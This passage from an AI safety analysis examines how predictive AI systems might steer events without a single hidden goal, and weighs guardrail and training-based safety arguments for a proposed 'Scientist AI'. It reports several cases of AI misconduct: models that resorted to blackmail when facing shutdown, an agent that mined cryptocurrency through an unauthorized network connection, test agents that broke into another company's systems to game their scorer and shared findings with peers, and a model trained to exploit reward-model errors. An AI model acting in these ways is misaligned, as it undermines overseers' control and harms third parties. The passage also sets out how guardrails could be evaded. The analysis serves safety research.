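Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training naturally produces reward-seeking, and the pursuit of other goals close to being selected, because these goals are simple and require no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. The arithmetic study showed that simplicity is an unreliable guide here. A kludge is a bundle of heuristics, so someone who thinks a trained network is such a bundle can accept everything the behavioral selection model implies about training and still expect kludges.

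The follow-up essay defends the model but acknowledges that the model ignores the effect of reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of an AI's motives. It adds that people's motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to evolution. The model is therefore better at predicting which patterns survive training than what those patterns later become.

The critiques of a single mesa-objective barely apply to this route, because training can strengthen a manipulative habit whether or not the network has an overall goal. If the critiques are right, though, the habit is less likely to lead the network to pursue the same result competently in unfamiliar situations. Consequence-invariant training would prevent training from strengthening the habit, but developers would also have to avoid subtle violations, such as choosing between two saved versions of a predictor by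 how well each did after release.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that makes itself true. King and Mertens think people are right to be suspicious of such predictions, even though it is hard to fault a prediction for being true. Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) made the problem well known among AI safety researchers. The story is about a powerful general-purpose predictor, trained by something like gradient descent, whose predictions can influence events.

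*Predictors as Agents* explains why a criterion of accuracy alone leads to steering the world. When people act on a prediction, it is accurate only if it is still right after they have acted. A prediction that meets this condition is called a fixed point, and there may be several.

The bank forecast has more than one. In an example by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers react. The actual probability of a run is then

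f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes 10%, a run has a 10% chance. If it publishes 90%, a run has a 90% chance. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, and evidence about the bank's finances can't favor one over the other. (60% is a fixed point as well, but an unstable one, since a forecast slightly above or below it leads to a probability that lies farther away still.)

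Now suppose something chooses the forecast to get the best expected score. The quadratic score is a standard way to reward forecasters. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that honesty earns the best expected score as long as forecasts can't affect events. With q as the actual probability, the expected score works out to

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The last term penalizes inaccuracy. The first two terms reward predictable events, since they are largest when q is close to 0 or 1. A forecaster can change these two terms only by influencing q, so one who can do that may gain by making the event more predictable.

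| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 percentage points, but this lowers the score very little, and the forecast makes the run more predictable. A system that maximized this score would therefore exaggerate the risk and bring down the bank, although nobody had given it any preference about banks.

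The example is not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of certainty. They also simulated 948 random ways a forecast might influence five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

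Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. When there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee this. Even with two, the rule has to make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favors some fixed points over others. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

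All of this assumes that something selects the forecast for its effects, such as training that rewards them or an inner search that has come to count them. Without such selection, the newspaper could still end up forecasting a 90% chance of a run. Suppose it publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and publishes that frequency the next time. Starting from 50%, the forecasts go to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and settle at about 10%. Starting from 70%, they go to 71.8% and settle at about 90%. Each new forecast only reports the latest data, but the starting point determines what happens to the banks. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such procedures safer because they lead to honest forecasts and don't select the fixed point for any purpose, but the procedures don't ensure that the fixed point is a good one.

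Something similar can happen to a system that applies Bayes' rule but publishes one hypothesis at a time, drawn at random according to its current probabilities. Suppose two hypotheses each name a different café as the one that will become fashionable. Each time the system publishes one, customers go to the café it names, and this new evidence favors that hypothesis by 2 to 1. If the system publishes the same hypothesis ten times in a row, its odds rise from even to 1,024 to 1. Which café becomes fashionable may therefore depend on chance in the first few draws.

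This kind of drift requires no search, objective or consistent drives, so none of the critiques weakens the argument that it could happen. They weaken only the argument that the network itself could pick forecasts for their effects. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice among self-consistent forecasts to ordinary code outside the Predictor. Somebody would still have to decide whether the newspaper should publish 10% or 90%, but the criteria would be explicit and others could audit them.

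### Imitating people who have goals

A network that predicts text may produce goal-directed behavior because the people who wrote the text had goals. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, the organization developing the Scientist AI, lists this as one source of implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified. The essay contrasts this with explicit agency, such as that of a program that keeps prompting a model until a task is finished. Anyone who reads the program can see why it keeps going.

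LawZero thinks implicit agency comes from both main stages of training. In pre-training, a language model learns to continue human text, including text by people who want to survive, win arguments or take revenge. In post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance on particular tasks. LawZero cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues on the resulting trade-off, in which the model acts more like a coherent agent but predicts the full range of human text less faithfully.

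A model can come to steer the world through imitation, without any change in its criterion. Suppose a user pastes a discussion among short sellers into a language model and asks whether the bank they are targeting will fail. A model that continues the discussion faithfully may exaggerate the danger, as the short sellers would. Its criterion is still only which words are likely to come next, but its output serves the short sellers' purpose. Marking claims in the Predictor's data is meant to prevent this.

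The evidence LawZero cites shows more clearly that implicit agency exists than where it comes from. In one set of experiments, several models controlled a fictional company's email account, learned that they faced shutdown, and resorted to blackmail. Outside the laboratory, researchers at Alibaba reported that an AI agent had opened a connection out of the company's network and used its computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero acknowledges that some of the experiments were contrived and that such studies don't necessarily trace the behavior to a cause. Most of these models had been trained by both imitation and reinforcement, so their behavior doesn't reveal how much each contributed. Running the same scenarios on versions of one model saved before and after post-training would be more informative.

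This evidence also does not point to a single goal. A Claude model stopped blackmailing when researchers told it to put ethical principles first. If self-preservation had been its one overriding objective, an instruction should not have stopped the blackmail so easily, unless the model had noticed it was being tested.

A natural explanation, from Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, is that language models simulate characters and that post-training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. A network that can continue both a miser's diary and a saint's would then have access to many goals, and the context would determine which one affects its output. Shard theorists would welcome this view. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also gives the network goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text. A model's threat to reveal an executive's affair could do much the same harm whether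 the network has a goal itself or plays a character who has one.

### Errors that work like goals

A predictor can also steer events through a mistake it keeps making. Suppose a city uses a predictor to estimate how likely each contractor's bridges are to need major repairs within ten years, and always hires the contractor with the lower estimate. The true probability is 10% for both Ashby and Brook, but the predictor's estimate for Brook is 14%. Ashby gets the next fifty contracts. Because Brook builds nothing, there are no new records to correct its estimate.

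The reversal test would show that the predictor did not want Ashby to win, though someone who saw only the contracts might conclude that it did. If the city began hiring the contractor with the *higher* figure, Brook would get the work, and the predictor would not adjust its figures to prevent this. Once the records of Brook's new bridges entered the training data, they would help correct the error. More evidence tends to remove a mistake, but a system that preferred Ashby could keep its preference when given the same evidence.

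This route needs no mesa-objective, and it may be more likely if the critiques are right. A heuristic bundle can be wrong in many separate places, and a network with context-dependent influences may be wrong only about certain contractors or in certain kinds of report. A deflationist could say that "it favors Ashby" is a fair summary as long as nobody expects the predictor to overcome obstacles, as a system with that goal might. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so the city would need some other protection against this one.

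### Two systems organized around a scorer

In two recent cases, AI systems centered their behavior on whatever was judging them. Marks and co-authors (2025) deliberately built one of these systems in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human raters and makes errors that a language model can exploit. Marks and co-authors taught a language model about such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that training had never rewarded. Three of four auditing teams, who knew nothing about the training, uncovered the objective.

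On the behavioral reading, this is good evidence of one broad goal, because "do whatever reward models rate highly" predicted new behavior that a list of the trained habits would not have predicted. It isn't evidence of search, since a single rule, "if reward models rate something highly, do it", plus stored facts about what they rate highly, could produce the same results without comparing any candidates. Because the researchers set out to create this objective, the case also can't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

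The other case was unintended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than the answers. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and the agents were looking for another way to pass.

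"Maximize my own score" explains much but not all of this. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to give other agents information about the scorer. Several of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had less to lose than it might appear. Others shared what they had found with no clear benefit to their own task, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their peers.

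The investigators used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents expressed while joining the attack. It labeled 97 agents as expressing interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully, and written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives an agent. So the finding supports a strong common influence, but it doesn't establish that each agent had one objective, let alone that they all had the same one. The investigation didn't cover how training produced the behavior.

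Neither system was trained only to approximate a posterior. Marks and co-authors rewarded their model for exploiting errors, and OpenAI's agents worked on tasks where a scorer judged the results of their actions. Both cases therefore bear mainly on training that selects for the effects of a model's outputs. A loss computed on a fixed archive also scores answers, but no answer can change the archive, so a predictor that learned only from such a loss would have had no training in influencing the data used to score it.

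Of the five routes, the critiques do the most damage to an inner search that starts to count effects.

| Route | Needs a single mesa-objective? | Heuristic-bundle view | Shard theory | Deflationary view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner search starts to count effects | No, but needs an internal criterion wherever harm is possible | Blocks it if the network never compares candidates | Limits it to some contexts | Removes the supposed cause but leaves behavior to test |
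| Training selects answers for their effects | No | Leaves it standing, but makes competent pursuit in new situations less likely | Leaves it standing, mostly in contexts like those in training | Leaves it standing |
| Predictions change what they predict | No | Weakens only the version in which the network picks forecasts for their effects | Limits that version to some contexts | Leaves it standing |
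| Imitation of goal-directed text | No | Leaves it standing | Fits it well, with different goals in different contexts | Leaves it standing |
| Persistent errors | No | May make it more likely | May confine errors to some contexts | Accepts the goal as a summary of the error's effects |

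## Arguing for safety without locating an objective

Most ways a predictor could steer events don't require a single mesa-objective, so an evaluator who looks for one and finds nothing has not shown that the predictor is safe. She needs an argument that doesn't depend on knowing what goals, if any, the network has. The designers of the Scientist AI have attempted two such arguments. In 2025 they argued that a hidden goal would make a theory longer and less accurate, and in 2026 that harmful patterns of answers are rare, whatever produces them.

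### What a hidden goal would cost

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider a theory in the Scientist AI's world model that explains the data but contains a hidden agenda. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would divide the theory's prior probability by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and they expect an elaborate agenda to need many more bits. Because the network that approximates the probabilities never has as much computation as it could use, working on a long-term plan for a takeover would also make some of its predictions less accurate. They add that this threat needs more research.

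The effect on accuracy can easily outweigh the effect on length. Suppose the theory with the agenda is ten bits longer but gives each of 1,000 records a probability 1% higher than its rival. Its likelihood is then 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times higher, which more than offsets the factor of 1,024 it loses for the extra bits. If it instead gives each record a probability 1% lower, its likelihood is about 23,000 times lower, in addition to the length penalty. An agenda that affects only answers about the future doesn't change predictions about the archive, so the only penalty is for its extra length.

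Those bits may be few, because a theory that predicts people well must already represent their planning. The agenda might then need only a connection from that machinery to the system's answers. Nobody has measured how long such a connection would be.

The prior also applies to theories, not to the network that handles them. A mesa-objective would be in the network's parameters, and their number is the same with or without one. The argument about accuracy still applies to the network because its computation is limited, but the factor of 1,024 does not.

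If the network is a bundle of heuristics, describing it may not require extra bits for a separate goal. Suppose the rule "companies tell the truth about the safety of their products" takes 12 bits, and an exception for companies that conceal defects takes 9 more. Under a preference for short theories, the version without the exception starts out 2⁹ = 512 times more probable, although it is the more dangerous of the two. If the archive contains few exposed cover-ups, that version may remain more probable, and a network that uses it will underestimate the danger whenever a company conceals a defect.

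A shard improves predictions in the contexts that formed it, which makes up for the bits needed to specify it. For example, a habit of giving reassuring probabilities might improve predictions about minor medical symptoms, most of which are harmless, and then carry over to chemical accidents. Confining the habit to medicine would take extra bits. The argument that added complexity lowers a model's prior probability therefore works best against an honest theory with a goal added to it, which the heuristic-bundle view and shard theory make less likely.

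### Starting from the harm

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues start from a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of that event both if the system releases an answer and if the answer is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the event's log odds by at least a set amount.

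Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and 0.2% if it releases it. Releasing the answer raises the log odds of harm by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it. If the Predictor mistakenly estimated the 0.2% as 0.12%, the estimated rise would be only 0.18 and the guardrail would release the answer.

In this argument, a Predictor is dangerous if its guarded answers, over a whole deployment, would raise the log odds of the harmful event above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The exact posterior gives the probability of the harm. The argument covers harms that no single mistake would cause, so a dangerous Predictor has to underestimate the harm either on many questions or by a very large amount.

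An inner optimizer could cause these errors deliberately, or they could be accidents of ordinary approximation. They could also arise if the Predictor gave a theory in which a hidden strategist produced the data more weight than the evidence supports. (If the theory deserved its weight, an honest Predictor would expect the strategist to cause harm, and the guardrail would withhold more.) The argument is meant to hold in all these cases, so it covers a network that searches on some inputs and follows rules on others, and an evaluator doesn't have to find out which it does.

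### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that nothing pushes the Predictor toward these errors. In the practical version of the requirement, the loss, the rule for updating parameters and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not reward or penalize a Predictor for what its answers would bring about. If the newspaper's forecasts calm depositors, the developers cannot count this in favor of keeping that version of the Predictor. They may include what happened in the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary observation. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, as the guardrail requires.

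The requirement also has a mathematical version, which concerns shuffles of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, under every such shuffle, it gives the same answer to a question and to the question's shuffled counterpart. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this property. A partly trained Predictor usually won't, because its errors will differ between a question and its counterpart, so they require only that training treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. They have not worked out exactly how the two versions are related, and they say that the mathematical one is hard to test from outside.

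They illustrate the property with a random walk. A counter moves one step left or right along the whole numbers, and the Predictor publishes the probability that the next step will be to the right. Any probability it publishes between 25% and 75% comes true, so requiring only accuracy would leave the Predictor free to steer the counter.

The prior gives equal probability to this world and its mirror image, in which left and right trade places and 3 becomes −3. A consequence-invariant Predictor must therefore give a right step from 3 the same probability as a left step from −3. So its probabilities for a right step from 3 and from −3 add up to 100%, and its probability for a right step from 0 is 50%.

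| Where the forecasts push the counter | Right step at −3 | Right step at 0 | Right step at 3 | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toward 5 from everywhere below it | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Toward 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Away from 0, toward 5 or −5 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

The rule prevents steering toward 5 from both sides of 0, but it doesn't prevent steering toward 0, as noted in the paper. It also allows a Predictor to drive the counter to the extremes, so the symmetry offers no protection if both extremes are harmful. Starting from 0, a counter that follows the forecasts in the last row takes about 8.5 steps on average to reach 5 or −5, compared with 25 if every forecast is 50%.

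In another version, the counter moves around a circle from a random starting point. Every rotation is then a symmetry, so the Predictor can't favor any position. The amount of protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has and on whether the Predictor's query language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it.

Real events may have few useful symmetries. A bank's failure and its survival are rarely equally likely, and swapping them would change much of what happens afterward. A preference for predictable events could also pass the symmetry test, because it favors certainty of either outcome equally. The practical requirement is more useful against such a preference, since training that never scores the effects of published forecasts can't reward the Predictor for making events predictable.

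### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training doesn't reward steering, it could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To bound the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups with about the same loss. They define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the parameters are random, before training.
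- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is that the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. Training is supposed to move Predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, and that movement doesn't count as enrichment in the bound.

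To use invented numbers, suppose that in the worst band one Predictor in a billion is dangerous. If training makes the dangerous share at most a thousand times larger, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can make the share a hundred million times larger, the limit is one in ten.

The inequality would hold even if training always produced a dangerous Predictor. In this example, C_bad would then have to be at least a billion, and the bound would show only that the probability is at most 1. The formula is reassuring only if there are separate reasons to think both quantities are small.

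Nobody can compute either of them in practice. Random parameters almost never give a low loss, so researchers can't estimate the dangerous share of a low-loss band by drawing random networks and keeping those that fall in the band. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it.

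They also suggest a test of C_bad. Researchers would choose a harmless stand-in for dangerous behavior and compare Predictors with the same loss. If the gradients or other quantities that guide training can predict which Predictors show the behavior, training may be able to concentrate on those Predictors by accident.

### Another argument from counting

The case for a small R_shell is a counting argument like the ones for scheming, but with the opposite conclusion. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The 2026 paper avoids one weakness of earlier counts by specifying how to draw a Predictor at random, which is to initialize a network in the usual way.

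But its case for expecting dangerous Predictors to be rare relies largely on counting possible patterns of answers. There are a vast number of questions a Predictor could get wrong, and only a few combinations of errors would keep a harmful plan going. The same kind of count would make it astronomically unlikely for a network trained on 992 addition problems to solve new ones, yet training produced a network that did. The rarity of a pattern among all possible patterns is therefore weak evidence about whether training will produce it.

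Bengio and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where they replace the simple product with a bound that includes a correction for the difference between a neutral count and actual initialization. The size of that correction for a real network remains unknown.

### Errors with a common cause

The paper illustrates a coordinated failure with a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 safety-critical turns for each user, or 10,000 turns in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues note that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

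The independence assumption matters a great deal if the Predictor is a heuristic bundle. Suppose one Predictor in a hundred has learned the rule "a calm conversation is a safe one", and that this rule alone produces all 10,000 errors. Then about one Predictor in a hundred is dangerous. If the errors instead require five independent rules, each as common as this one, the share is one in ten billion. The share depends on the number of independent causes, which may be far smaller than the number of questions. Applying the bound to heuristic bundles in this way is an inference from the critiques, not a result in the paper.

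There is evidence that one habit can cause many errors in the same direction. In the chess experiments, a tendency toward caution seems to have made Leela's network reject thousands of winning moves, although nothing suggests that it was trying to lose. In the arithmetic experiments, too, single rules affected the answers to many problems. Neither study involved estimates of harm, so the results show that shared errors are possible but not how common such errors would be in a Predictor.

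An even simpler flaw could defeat the guardrail. Suppose a poorly trained Predictor gives the same probability of harm whether or not the chatbot sends a reply. A guardrail that compares the two probabilities would compute a difference of zero on every turn, so it would approve all 10,000 replies at any threshold above zero. Training should correct this flaw, but the Predictor might remain insensitive to one kind of effect, such as a user's slowly growing dependence on the chatbot. Testing the guardrail on replies already known to cause that kind of harm could reveal the problem without any theory about the network's goals.

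Bengio and colleagues partly address the problem of shared errors by requiring training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. A rule that misjudges many of these questions should then raise the loss, so training should tend to correct it. How strongly it does so depends on the weights. If questions about harm make up 5% of the training questions and the rule misjudges a tenth of them, its errors affect only 0.5% of all training questions. The main bound also uses the worst band at any loss, so common shared errors in a single band would spoil it. The version in the appendix is less strict because it weights each band by the probability that training is in that band.

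In the appendix's simplest case, a Predictor's total deviation from the posterior is fixed, and every way of distributing it over the questions is equally likely. If there are 10,000 independent questions and 100 of them matter for the harm, then on average 1% of the squared deviation falls on those 100. If danger requires at least 5% to fall there, the paper's formula implies that fewer than one in 10⁸⁹ of the possible distributions are dangerous. The appendix also describes how this protection could disappear.

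That figure holds only if the deviation doesn't tend to fall on the questions about harm. If the Predictor's typical errors already put 5% of the deviation there, the formula gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent behind the rarity claim "can collapse" if harmful deviations line up with directions in which Predictors can vary widely without changing the loss much. A rule that many safety questions share but training rarely tests could produce such a direction.

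### What the designers leave open

An accurate Predictor could also let harm through in small steps. Suppose each of 100 replies raises the log odds of harm by 0.05, below the guardrail's threshold of 0.1, and the effects add up. The guardrail would approve every reply, but together the replies would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior's own guarded answers stay within the overall limit. They say developers must check this assumption for each deployment.

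They also offer a weaker result for readers who think training might increase the dangerous share. As computation increases, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior's guarded answers are safe, the Predictor's answers become safe in the limit. This result needs no assumption about C_bad, but it doesn't establish how much computation is enough or whether a Predictor deployed earlier would be safe.

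They concede that an inner optimizer could remain in the Predictor's weights and produce mostly coherent explanations while influencing the answers that matter for safety. Either the statements that the Explainer proposes would then reveal it, or it would have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which the bound is supposed to make unlikely. If shared heuristics make coordinated errors common, an inner optimizer that produces them also becomes less implausible.

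They also acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. A Predictor may represent some things that can't be put into words, and the Explainer would never propose these. They argue that their guarantee doesn't depend on solving this problem, because hidden knowledge does harm only through wrong answers. This is true of the guarantee, but an evaluator still can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from ignorance or concealment, and more data might correct only the errors that come from ignorance.

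Several requirements remain untested in a working system. These include the method for marking text as claims, the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare for any specific harm, and the idea that training on claims and measurements gives the Predictor's statements their intended meaning. The guarantee covers one Predictor, not several that interact.

LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. It also calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The second description is more useful to somebody deciding whether to deploy a Predictor.

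### Responses from other researchers

Published responses to the Scientist AI mostly address other parts of the proposal. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, wants to eliminate the choice among several self-fulfilling forecasts, because a capable system could learn to influence events through that choice. Heitzig would have the system report a range set by a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to audited code.

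Under a mild assumption, one end of the range is the probability of the event if the system gives no answer, and the other is the forecast that repeated questioning settles on. For the newspaper's bank, if the chance of a run would be 5% without a forecast, the system would report a range of 5% to 10%. A variant that has to include every self-fulfilling forecast can give a very vague answer, and here its range would cover at least 5% to 90%.

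This would remove one opportunity for a hidden goal without anyone having to find the goal. But the method takes the system's estimate of how people will react as given, so an error in it, deliberate or not, would still distort the range.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes an earlier harm bound from a 2025 paper by Bengio and others. That bound assumes the correct model of the world is among those the system considers. The critique argues that, for a system that answers questions about almost anything, checking this assumption would mean checking that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The 2026 argument makes a similar assumption and uses the posterior to decide which Predictors are dangerous. If a hazard is missing from the posterior, a Predictor that also misses it will count as safe.

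*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a danger that doesn't depend on any error. An honest answer to the question of how to cure cancer might be a plan that includes building an AI agent. The Predictor would have no hidden goal, so the prior-cost argument would not apply. The guardrail would have to account for the chance that people follow the plan and the agent causes harm.

*AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding the Predictor with different and partly independent controls. How much they help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two checks each miss 1% of harmful answers and their misses are independent, one in 10,000 will get past both. The second check adds nothing if both rely on the same misleading cue and miss the same answers, so one in 100 still gets through. Two copies of one Predictor, or two models trained on much the same text, may therefore provide less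 protection than one would expect from their separate scores.

### Which methods lose their target

If a network has no single mesa-objective, a developer has no single goal to probe for, extract, compare with the base objective and correct. Editing a criterion that the network uses only for route planning won't change how it estimates medical risks. The argument that a separate goal lowers a theory's prior probability by making the theory longer is also much weaker, because there may be no such goal.

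Interpretability can still be useful when researchers aren't looking for an objective. They could disable one learned rule at a time and count how many of the Predictor's harm estimates change together. If a few rules control thousands of estimates, treating those estimates as independent would make dangerous errors look much rarer than they are. Researchers could also check for search within particular contexts, such as questions about banks.

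Consequence-invariant training does not depend on locating an objective in the network, because its practical version places a requirement on the training procedure. An auditor can check that requirement by reading the loss, the update rule, and the records of how the developers chose among saved versions, without understanding the network. The auditor would need all the records, because one informal decision to keep the version that customers liked best could violate the requirement.

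Evaluators can also test behavior without identifying a network's objective. They can reverse how people use an answer, reword a question, or give a guardrail examples of known harms. These tests can reveal a dangerous tendency whether it comes from a goal, a shard or a bad rule. But passing them in one context is limited evidence about behavior in another, particularly if different rules control the answers there. If a guardrail will check both chatbot replies and chemical procedures, evaluators would have to test it on known harms in both.
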